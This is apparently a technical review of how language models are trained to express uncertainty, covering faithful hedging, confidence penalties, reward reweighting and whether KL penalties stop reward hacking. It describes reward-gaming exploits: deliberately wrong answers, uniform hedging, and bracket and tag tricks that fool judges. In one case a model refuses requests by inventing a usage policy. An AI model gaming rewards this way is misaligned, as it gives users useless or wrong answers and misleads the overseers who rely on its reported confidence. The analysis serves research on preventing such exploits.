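Where hedges appear affects whether users accept a turn. In the user study *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), acceptance of wrong turns in a shared task fell from 59% to 34% when hedges appeared on exactly those turns, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. The study also tested a detector whose flags were right 69% of the time. When it wrongly hedged a correct turn, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, but the drop on the errors it caught was too small to rule out chance.

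Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that each hedge should be *faithful*, reflecting the model's own uncertainty about that particular answer. How confident a model sounds should match how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. They acknowledge that faithful hedges can't flag errors the model makes consistently.

They argue for hedging over abstention because models poorly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. A hedge would let the user keep those answers and treat them with caution.

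*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Faithful Uncertainty Tuning*, which trains models to match their wording to their uncertainty without using a reward. For each question, the method samples ten answers and measures what fraction of the others are consistent with each one. It converts that fraction into a phrase, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. A second model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model learns to imitate the result. Because the phrases vary with the consistency of the samples, a model that hedged every answer alike would imitate the training data poorly.

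The faithfulness of the open model OLMo2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the factual questions in PopQA, while its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9%. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between how certain an answer sounds and how consistent the model's sampled answers are, averaged over ten equal bands of consistency. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, which Eikema and colleagues treat as the score of a model whose wording has no relation to its confidence. But a model that added "it is possible" to every answer would have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would score about 0.75.

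The improvement over a constant hedge is therefore much smaller than the rise from 0.52 to 0.78. A simpler version of the method, which adds the phrase at the end of the answer, scored 0.73 and would score below the constant hedge. The tuned models varied their wording, so they weren't exploiting this weakness, but a developer who used the score as a reward would encourage indiscriminate hedging.

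The tuned OLMo used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in more than half of its PopQA answers, as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A plain "I don't know" would serve the reader better. Where the interwoven version did much worse than the untuned model, it was mostly because it expressed too little confidence in answers that the model gave consistently.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use faithfulness as a reward but keep the wording of hedges out of the training. The model first learns to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence, and a separate model later turns the numbers into hedges. One reason they give is that reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, and measures of faithfulness don't penalise repeating the same hedge.

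The reward also includes correctness and calibration against the true answers, because a model that always gave the same wrong answer with full confidence would be perfectly faithful. The model also predicts how many of its confidence scores are faithful, and accurate predictions give its more faithful answers up to twice the weight in training. The method improved faithfulness across ten tasks while preserving accuracy, and human raters preferred its hedges to those of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average.

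Turning numbers into words is a separate source of error. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe simulated predictions with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually repeated their choice when given the same prediction again, but they sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability. Supplying the exact figures didn't solve the problem.

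Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore choose the words from a lexicon. Their system estimates the confidence in a finished answer, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up hedges that convey the corrected level. Since readers interpret the same hedge differently, the lexicon stores a range of probabilities for each phrase, though these ratings came from language models. The system reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar types of question. It rewrites answers after training, so the answering model gets no reward for hedging. However, the hedges can be no more informative than the confidence estimates used to choose them.

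## What do penalties on low confidence do to a calibrated model?

If a calibrated model reports its confidence as a number and is trained on the Brier score, penalizing low confidence to stop it from hedging on questions it can answer makes it overconfident. In its simplest form, the penalty also adds no incentive to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Changing how much weight the score gives to different confidence levels can strengthen that incentive while keeping honest reporting optimal.

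### Three simple charges

With the Brier score alone, the expected reward is −(c − p)² − p(1 − p), where c is the model's stated confidence and p is its probability of being correct. The slope of this reward with respect to c is 2(p − c), which is zero at c = p, so the best report is p. A penalty on low confidence adds another slope, and the best report moves to where the two sum to zero.

Suppose the designer charges μ(1 − c) on every answer, so that full confidence is free and zero confidence costs μ. The slope becomes 2(p − c) + μ, and the best report is p + μ/2. If the charge applies only to correct answers, it adds a slope of μp on average, and the best report is p(1 + μ/2). A charge of μc(1 − c) is highest at 0.5 and zero at both ends of the scale. It makes the slope 2(p − c) − μ(1 − 2c), and for μ below 1 the best report is (p − μ/2)/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.2, and with reports kept between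 0 and 1, the results are:

| True chance p | μ(1 − c), all answers | μ(1 − c), correct answers only | μc(1 − c), all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With the penalty, a model that is right nine times in ten reports a confidence at or near 1. A user who checks only answers with confidence below 0.95 would stop checking this model's answers, although one in ten is wrong.

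The penalties also do little to discourage a constant hedge. In the earlier example, with p = 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, always reporting 0.6 scores 0.09 worse than honest reporting. The flat penalty on all answers leaves this gap unchanged because it raises every report by the same amount. Penalizing only correct answers widens the gap to 0.109, and a penalty of c(1 − c) widens it to 0.1125. Multiplying the Brier score by 1.25 also widens it to 0.1125, without biasing the reports.

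A flat penalty could correct a model that understates its confidence by the same amount on every answer. If training had left every reported confidence 0.1 too low, μ = 0.2 would cancel the error.

### When the charge makes wrong answers pay

The reward that Damani and colleagues introduced gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. An honest answer then earns p² on average and a deliberately wrong one at most 0, so a deliberate error never pays. Adding the charge on correct answers can undo this protection. At the best report, the expected reward becomes

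p²(1 + μ/2)² − μp.

A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence still earns 0, so it scores better than an honest attempt whenever p is below μ/(1 + μ/2)². At μ = 0.2, this threshold is about 0.165, and an honest attempt with p = 0.1 earns −0.008 on average. This happens because a correct answer given with almost no confidence now earns about −μ, less than a wrong answer given with the same confidence. That breaks one of the conditions Tan and colleagues derive for a reward that can't be gamed by deliberate errors.

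At μ = 0.2, the incentive to make deliberate errors is at most about 0.008 points per question, so random variation in the sampled answers might hide it. At μ = 1, deliberate errors raise the expected score for any p below 0.44, by up to 0.11 points.

The designer can avoid the problem by giving a bonus of μc for correct answers. The model still reports the same inflated confidence, p(1 + μ/2), but its expected reward is p²(1 + μ/2)², which is never negative. The two versions differ only by a constant μ on each correct answer, a difference that matters only if the model can choose to be wrong.

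Penalizing c(1 − c) causes a milder problem under the same reward. When p is below μ/2, the best confidence is 0, where correct and wrong answers both receive zero reward. At μ = 0.2, the model therefore has no incentive to try on questions it has less than a 10% chance of answering correctly.

### Other ways to discourage uncertainty

Sahoo suggested an absolute-difference penalty but didn't test it. For an outcome of 0 or 1, the absolute difference equals the squared difference plus c(1 − c), so this penalty is the Brier score plus the third charge at μ = 1. At that strength the squared terms cancel, so the best report is always at one end of the scale.

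Averaging outcomes makes this kind of penalty distort reported confidence much less, though the reward is still not proper. Tan and colleagues describe a reward from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) that uses the absolute difference between c and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Under an absolute difference, a model does best by reporting the median of the target. If the target were the share of correct answers among eight samples, a model with p = 0.9 should report 0.875, whereas with a single outcome it should report 1.

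A loss can also penalise a classifier for being accurate but uncertain. One such loss sets a confidence cut-off for "certain" and adds a penalty of μ when a prediction is right but uncertain, or wrong but certain. If the prediction has probability p of being right, the expected penalty is μp for a report below the cut-off and μ(1 − p) for a report above it. With a cut-off of 0.8 and μ = 0.2, adding this penalty to the Brier score makes 0.8 the best report for every p between 0.6 and 0.8, so a model that minimises the loss gives the same report for all of them.

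A designer could encourage resolution directly by rewarding the spread of stated confidences, but this would reward extra spread whether or not it reflects any knowledge. If the designer adds μ times the variance of the confidences to the reward, the highest-scoring reports move away from their average. At μ = 0.2, honest confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.975 and 0.225.

Rewarding a model for how it ranks its answers by confidence doesn't have this problem. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Tan and colleagues cite, proposes a reward that optimises the area under the risk-coverage curve. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores badly, but reporting 0.61 and 0.59 for two answers still scores as well as reporting 0.9 and 0.3, because only the order matters.

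A coverage target requires the model to answer a set share of questions. Davidov and colleagues do this in evaluation by setting their cut-off to produce a given abstention rate. The target doesn't change the confidence estimates, but someone has to choose the right share. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a target of 80% forces the model to answer 30 hard ones, and 32.5% of its answers are then wrong. If a designer instead penalizes each abstention by μ during training, the model should answer when p exceeds (λ − μ)/(1 + λ). At λ = 4.5, a penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.64.

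Sahoo also suggests, but does not test, a limit on how far calibration error may rise above the starting model's. Such a limit would detect inflated confidence but not constant hedging, which can have zero calibration error.

Sahoo tested a reward for sounding sure, worth up to 0.5 for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". The test is weak evidence about stated confidence because Sahoo combined this reward with the one for agreeing with wrong answers and measured confidence from the probabilities of multiple-choice options.

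### Reweighting the score instead

A designer can make hedging more costly without biasing the reports by building the score from the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) and answering pays when p is above t. Imagine many users who see the same answer with the same stated confidence c, but have different thresholds t. Those with thresholds below c accept the answer, and the rest treat it as an abstention. Tan and colleagues add up the rewards over all thresholds, giving each a weight w(t):

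reward if correct = ∫ w(t) dt, from 0 to c

reward if wrong = −∫ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to c.

Raising c slightly adds the users whose thresholds are close to c. Their average contribution is w(c) × (p − c)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it. The model should therefore report c = p, as long as the weights are positive everywhere. If the weight were zero between 0.6 and 0.9, all reports in that range would get the same score, and a model with p = 0.9 could report 0.6 without lowering its score.

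Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives the correctness-plus-Brier reward, which Tan and colleagues call Brier-1. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier-log hybrid, in which a correct answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* gets Brier-1 from equal weights only because it first rescales the rewards so that a correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one at every threshold. In the original rule, that difference is 1/(1 − t), which is 10 at t = 0.9.

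Tan and colleagues define two families of rewards on either side of Brier-1. The weights in Overconfidence-k are proportional to (1 − t)/(1 + kt), and those in Underconfidence-k to (1 − t)/(1 + k(1 − t)). Both approach Brier-1 as k nears zero. As k grows, Overconfidence-k concentrates its weight on low thresholds, where errors are penalized lightly, and approaches a reward for correctness alone, while Underconfidence-k approaches the Brier-log hybrid. Each family is named for the error it penalizes less, so Overconfidence-k penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it by the same amount.

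The formulas give these weights and expected costs of misreporting, where every scheme pays 1 for a correct answer at full confidence:

| Scheme | Weight at t = 0.1 | Weight at t = 0.8 | Cost of saying 0.6 when p = 0.9 | Cost of saying 0.9 when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 2.54 | 0.19 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Brier-1 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.139 | 0.171 |
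| Brier-log hybrid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.161 | 0.255 |

Despite its name, Overconfidence-k gives the smallest penalty for saying 0.6 on a question with p = 0.9, so it is a poor choice for discouraging that kind of hedging. The penalty for a hedge depends on the weight between the stated and the true confidence, so discouraging hedges on questions the model should be sure of requires more weight on high thresholds. For example, adding a weight of 1 between 0.6 and 0.9 to Brier-1 raises the penalty for that hedge from 0.09 to 0.25. Unlike a penalty on low confidence, the added weight also increases the penalty for exaggeration, from 0.04 to 0.17 for claiming 0.9 when p = 0.7.

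The drawback is that the added weight penalizes honest mistakes more harshly. A wrong answer at confidence 0.9 loses 1.09 more points than before, which could make training less stable.

A model that maximises expected reward exactly should report its average estimate of its chance of success, p, even when it is unsure of p, because expected reward is linear in p. Tan and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty gives a model an incentive to lean in the direction with the smaller penalty, but the incentive comes from noise in the report itself. If p = 0.7 and each report lands 0.2 above or below the value the model aims for, it should aim for 0.7 under Brier-1, 0.74 under Overconfidence-4 and 0.6 under the Brier-log hybrid. How far these schemes bias a trained model therefore depends on how imprecisely it reports.

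### How the schemes performed in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with these rewards on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two documents from each question, so the models sometimes lacked evidence they needed. They measured *calibration bias*, which is accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence.

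| Scheme | Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | Qwen 2.5 3B, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3 4B, modified HotpotQA | Gemma 4 E2B, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −0.32 | −0.55 | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Brier-1 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| Underconfidence-4 | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
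| Brier-log hybrid | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.02 |

The first two rows are clearly the most overconfident, as the theory predicts, but the order below them is unreliable. On modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 was less overconfident with Overconfidence-4 than with Brier-1, and Qwen 3 was more overconfident with the Brier-log hybrid than with Brier-1. Differences of a few hundredths may only be variation between training runs. Even at the underconfident end, most of the models stayed slightly overconfident.

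The results on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, also bear on hedging. Qwen 2.5 got about 95% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones right under every scheme in this table:

| Scheme | Average confidence, easy | Average confidence, hard | AUROC, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Brier-1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
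| Underconfidence-4 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Of the four schemes that score confidence, Overconfidence-4 produced the most hedging, with confidence on easy and hard problems differing by only 0.20. This fits the calculated penalties, since Overconfidence-4 penalizes a constant hedge the least. The Brier-log hybrid had a higher AUROC than Overconfidence-4 in five of the six combinations of model and dataset without serious formatting problems. But the difference was under 0.04 in four of those five, so the evidence for a general pattern is modest.

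Heavier weights on high thresholds lowered accuracy. On DeepMath-103K, a harder mathematics set, Qwen 2.5 got 26% right with the Brier-log hybrid, compared with 41% with Brier-1 and 42% with correctness alone.

Qwen 3 also abstained more often. On the modified HotpotQA questions with both relevant documents removed, it abstained 6% of the time after training on correctness alone, 12% with Overconfidence-4, 25% with Brier-1 and 26% with the hybrid. The untrained model had abstained 27% of the time. A likely reason is that the schemes with more weight on high thresholds give little reward for attempting a hard question. At p = 0.1, an honest attempt has an average reward of 0.1 under correctness alone, 0.018 under Overconfidence-4, 0.01 under Brier-1 and 0.005 under the hybrid. Attempting an answer is still optimal, but the incentive may be too weak to train away the model's tendency to abstain.

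### Letting the user set the threshold

Another option is to state the threshold in the prompt, so that a user who finds the model too cautious can lower it to get more answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes an early failure of this approach, in which the model's refusal rate didn't change with the threshold. The model often refused too much even at a threshold of zero, where errors carried no penalty.

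*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As in the abstention experiments, this division removes all information about the size of the penalty when a group has only two distinct rewards, and groups with three were rare. Dropping the division restores that information, but a wrong answer at t = 0.9 then loses 9 points, and such answers can dominate training.

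They therefore multiply all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b. At t = 0.9 and b = 1, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, so the break-even point is still 0.9. They raise b from 0 to 1 during training, to give a strong signal early and stability later.

With this method, as the stated accuracy threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B-Base's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model was still overconfident at the top of the range, where its accuracy was about 9 points below the threshold.

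### Deciding when a model should be sure

An anti-hedging penalty would be easier to defend if it applied only when the model should be confident, but that requires an estimate of p. A dataset's difficulty labels are a poor substitute. On BigMath, the model trained with Brier-1 was underconfident by 0.09 on easy problems and overconfident by 0.19 on hard ones. A flat penalty large enough to correct the easy problems would increase overconfidence on the hard ones to 0.28.

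Qwen may not have been hedging. Its overall calibration error was only 0.024, and Tan and colleagues had sorted the problems by how often a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved them, using labels Qwen couldn't see. If a calibrated model can only partly recognise difficulty, its average confidence in each group will be closer to the overall average than the group's true success rate is, as with the forecaster in the earlier example who reported 0.78 and 0.42 instead of 0.9 and 0.3. Penalising the model's lower confidence on easy problems would also raise its confidence on hard problems that look easy.

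A designer could instead estimate p from the model's own samples, as some adaptive refusal rewards do. Suppose the model samples eight answers to each question, and all eight receive a penalty of 0.2 × (1 − c) if at least seven are correct. This happens 81% of the time when p = 0.9 and 26% of the time when p = 0.7, so the model scores best by reporting 0.98 and 0.73. Estimation errors therefore extend the penalty to questions where doubt is justified. Even on the questions it is meant for, the penalty raises an accurate report of 0.9 to an overconfident 0.98.

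If the estimate is accurate enough to determine where a penalty should apply, it can replace the penalty. The designer can reward the model for a small squared difference between c and the share of correct samples. On average this share equals p, so honest reporting is optimal. The irreducible part of the score also falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/8, or from 0.09 to about 0.011 at p = 0.9, so the training signal is less noisy.

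This target also has limits. It gives every answer to a question the same confidence, even if the model has better grounds for one answer than another. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, its right and wrong answers both get a target of 0.5, and it isn't rewarded for recognising which is which. The samples also measure accuracy only on the training questions. If repeated training has raised that accuracy to 95% while accuracy on new questions is 80%, the model will learn to be overconfident on new questions, and a penalty on low confidence would make that worse.

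## Does keeping a model near its starting point stop reward hacking?

The KL penalty is the most widely used safeguard against reward hacking, and it doesn't require the designer to know the exploit in advance. In Che and colleagues' work, it failed to prevent total refusal because its effect weakened as answers became rare. Whether it works against other exploits depends on how often the starting model produces them and how much reward they earn.

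### How much an exploit has to earn

The distribution that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence is the starting model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. So if one behaviour earns Δ more reward than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(Δ/β).

Take the earlier example of a reward that consists of the Brier score alone, where a deliberately wrong answer earns about 0.24 more than an honest one with p = 0.6. Suppose the starting model gives such an answer once in a thousand responses and is otherwise honest. At the optimum, the exploit's share of responses is:

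| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 11% |
| 0.03 | 2,981 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 26 billion | almost 100% |

The penalty might therefore prevent uniform hedging. If the starting model seldom hedges, hedging has to earn much more reward than plain answers before it becomes the model's usual response. But over most of the typical range that Che and colleagues give for β (0.001 to 0.05), the reward from the exploit in the table outweighs the penalty.

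The formula also implies that the odds between two equally rewarded answers never change. A KL penalty therefore preserves any exploit that the starting model already has and that earns the same reward as a correct answer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this by training a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the wrong answers' share of accepted responses from about 13% to under 3%. Raising β to 0.3 returned that share to its starting level, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

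### Over-optimisation and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true reward as a model optimises an imperfect one. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, then trained a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

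true reward = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and further training makes the model worse.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the true score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of true score against distance, so they compared it to early stopping. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the true score. They warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings. Training the proxy on more data raised the true score more reliably.

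Later work partly supports them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models against language-model judges and left the penalty out by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

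*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports one set of experiments in which a KL penalty helped even though every run stopped early, at a point chosen by its win rate on the training prompts. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it. Two smaller models also did better with the penalty.

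The same work compared penalties on GSM8K, with either a small language model or a fixed rule judging the answers. These are the true accuracies on test problems:

| Judge and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
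| Fixed rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, models learned to exploit the language-model judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented this in the larger model, although that comparison includes only one run with the penalty and one without. Under the fixed rule, which is much harder to exploit, the smaller model scored eight points lower with the penalty than without it.

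The gradient penalty in the last column lets the model move away from its starting point but penalises steep slopes in the reward, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks. Its inventors acknowledge that it could favour a flat exploit. Total refusal may be such an exploit, since Che and colleagues measured a reward gradient of exactly zero there. A penalty on the size of the gradient would then not move the model away from refusing.

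### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). The model has barely changed, so its answers are no more useful than before. With a heavy enough tail, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero.

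If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that scored unusually well with one of them. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of divergence from the starting model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice, so light tails alone don't guarantee that the true reward will keep growing.

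A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. The Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so the same shift of one response in a thousand could change the average by at most 0.001. The Brier-log hybrid has no limit on the penalty for a wrong answer, but its reward never exceeds 1. Hedging instead exploits these rewards by gaining a little on most questions, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Penalising outputs or their consequences

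*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tests two penalties for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty compares the trained and starting models' distributions of outputs in each situation. The paper's alternative compares how often the models reach each situation and what they do there. The tests cover several tasks, including a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method, and higher is better.

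| Training | Insulin (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on outputs | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | – |

The output penalty prevented disaster on every task, but on the insulin and pandemic tasks it produced no real improvement over the starting policy. A pump that gives slightly less insulin at each step has a similar output distribution, yet the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two penalties are identical, so switching penalties doesn't help with hedging in question answering, though it could help with agents that act over many steps.

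Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which penalises rare behaviour far more. If the starting model shows a behaviour with probability q and training makes it certain, the KL divergence is ln(1/q) and the chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. For q = 0.05 these are 3.0 and 19, and for q = 0.001 they are 6.9 and 999. On the chatbot task, chi-squared did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81). They prove that true reward can't fall below the starting policy's if the gain in proxy reward is large enough relative to the chi-squared divergence. The required gain is larger when proxy and true reward are weakly correlated. The guarantee is less useful against a hedge that the starting model already uses in one answer out of 20, because the divergence, and therefore the penalty, for hedging everywhere is then modest.

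### Why large runs drop the penalty

Many recent developers have dropped the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 among the projects that did so. The Skywork team found that the penalty held their model so close to its starting point that its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty is suited to training with learned reward models and may be unnecessary when a program can check the answer.

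That argument is weaker for calibration. A program can check whether an answer is right and compute its Brier score exactly, but even when a reward is computed perfectly, the behavior that maximizes it can be useless, as the deliberately wrong answers show.

Dropping the penalty for moving away from the starting model often makes little difference to accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) found that a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty but lost more of its earlier knowledge.

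Other developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the starting model with a recent copy of the trained one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) did this because the model moves far from its starting point over thousands of training steps. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that without resets, the penalty comes to dominate training and updates shrink. But resets remove the protection that comes from an exploit being rare at the start. If training reaches the optimum in each round, the exploit's odds are multiplied by exp(Δ/β) every time. In the earlier example with β = 0.05, deliberately wrong answers would rise from 0.1% of responses to 11% after one round and 94% after two. Resets can still help in practice. In the gradient-penalty experiments, they raised a small summarisation model's win rate from 62% to 78%, which no fixed β could match.

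### Limiting selection instead of training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and optimise only when it answers. In *best-of-n* selection, the model samples n answers and the one that a reward model scores highest is used. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, there is one best n, beyond which the selected answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

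Khalaf and colleagues' method, *HedgeTune*, finds that point using examples scored by both the proxy and the true reward. It can also tune a softer selection rule, which favors high-scoring answers but doesn't always pick them. They use "hedging" to mean relying less on the proxy reward, which is unrelated to whether the answers express uncertainty.

HedgeTune could still limit hedged answers if the proxy reward overrates them. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are hedged and the proxy always ranks those first. The selected answer is then hedged 19% of the time with four samples, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. A developer who sees too much hedging can lower the number of samples, n, at once, whereas a model trained to hedge needs retraining. But HedgeTune needs a true reward that gives useless hedging a low score. If its examples are scored only for calibration error, it may choose an n that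 still produces too many hedged answers.

### What a uniform hedge costs

Current models rarely state low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models, and each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses. A model trained to always do so would therefore have a KL divergence from its starting point of at least ln 20, or about 3 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty for 3 nats is only 0.03 points per question. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n, picking the best of about 54 sampled answers also produces a divergence of 3 nats.

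The KL penalty for a verbal hedge likewise depends on how often the starting model would have written it. Once the model has written "possibly", the rest of the sentence can closely match what the starting model would write, so a longer answer needn't incur a larger penalty. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that training models to be helpful assistants changes few word choices, mostly stylistic ones such as transitions and safety disclaimers. The work on direct alignment found that models with a smaller KL budget rely more on simple features such as length. Neither measured hedging, but both suggest that a small KL budget still allows a change of style.

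A KL penalty may penalize better reasoning more than hedging. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's predictions were nearly unchanged at more than 98% of token positions in one run, and at more than 83% in another that had no KL penalty. Even so, if 2% of the tokens in a 5,000-token solution each shift by 0.1 nats, the total is 10 nats. Suppose this improvement adds 0.2 points to the reward, while a uniform hedge adds 0.1 points and shifts the model by 3 nats. If the penalty is β points per nat, the better reasoning raises the net reward only when β is below 0.02, but the hedge raises it until β reaches 0.033. Between those values, the penalty discourages the better reasoning but not the hedge. With other numbers the order could reverse.

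A uniform hedge may be even easier to learn because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Li and colleagues trained a model on 64 multiplication problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share of the model's responses that were accepted rose by 66 percentage points. When a different wrong answer was accepted on each problem, the share fell by 10 points. An answer's probability rises with training on each problem where it is accepted and falls with training on each problem where it is rejected. A hedge that earns reward on every question resembles the shared wrong answer, though the experiment used a planted two-digit string and a very small model.

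Large models can find exploits that work on almost any prompt. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, and it learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and declare the refusal appropriate. On a creative-writing benchmark, this strategy won about 90% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The starting model may also be a poor anchor for confidence. The models Wang and colleagues tested already gave a few high confidence values to right and wrong answers alike. After training with the correctness-plus-Brier reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A KL penalty would discourage such a model from reporting 0.3 on a hard question, even though calibration requires low confidence there.

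To fix this, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale. Each example's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on the question and a score for whether that particular answer was right. The fine-tuning improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers under five reinforcement-learning methods. A model prepared this way should also be a better reference for a KL penalty, because staying close to it would preserve varied confidences.

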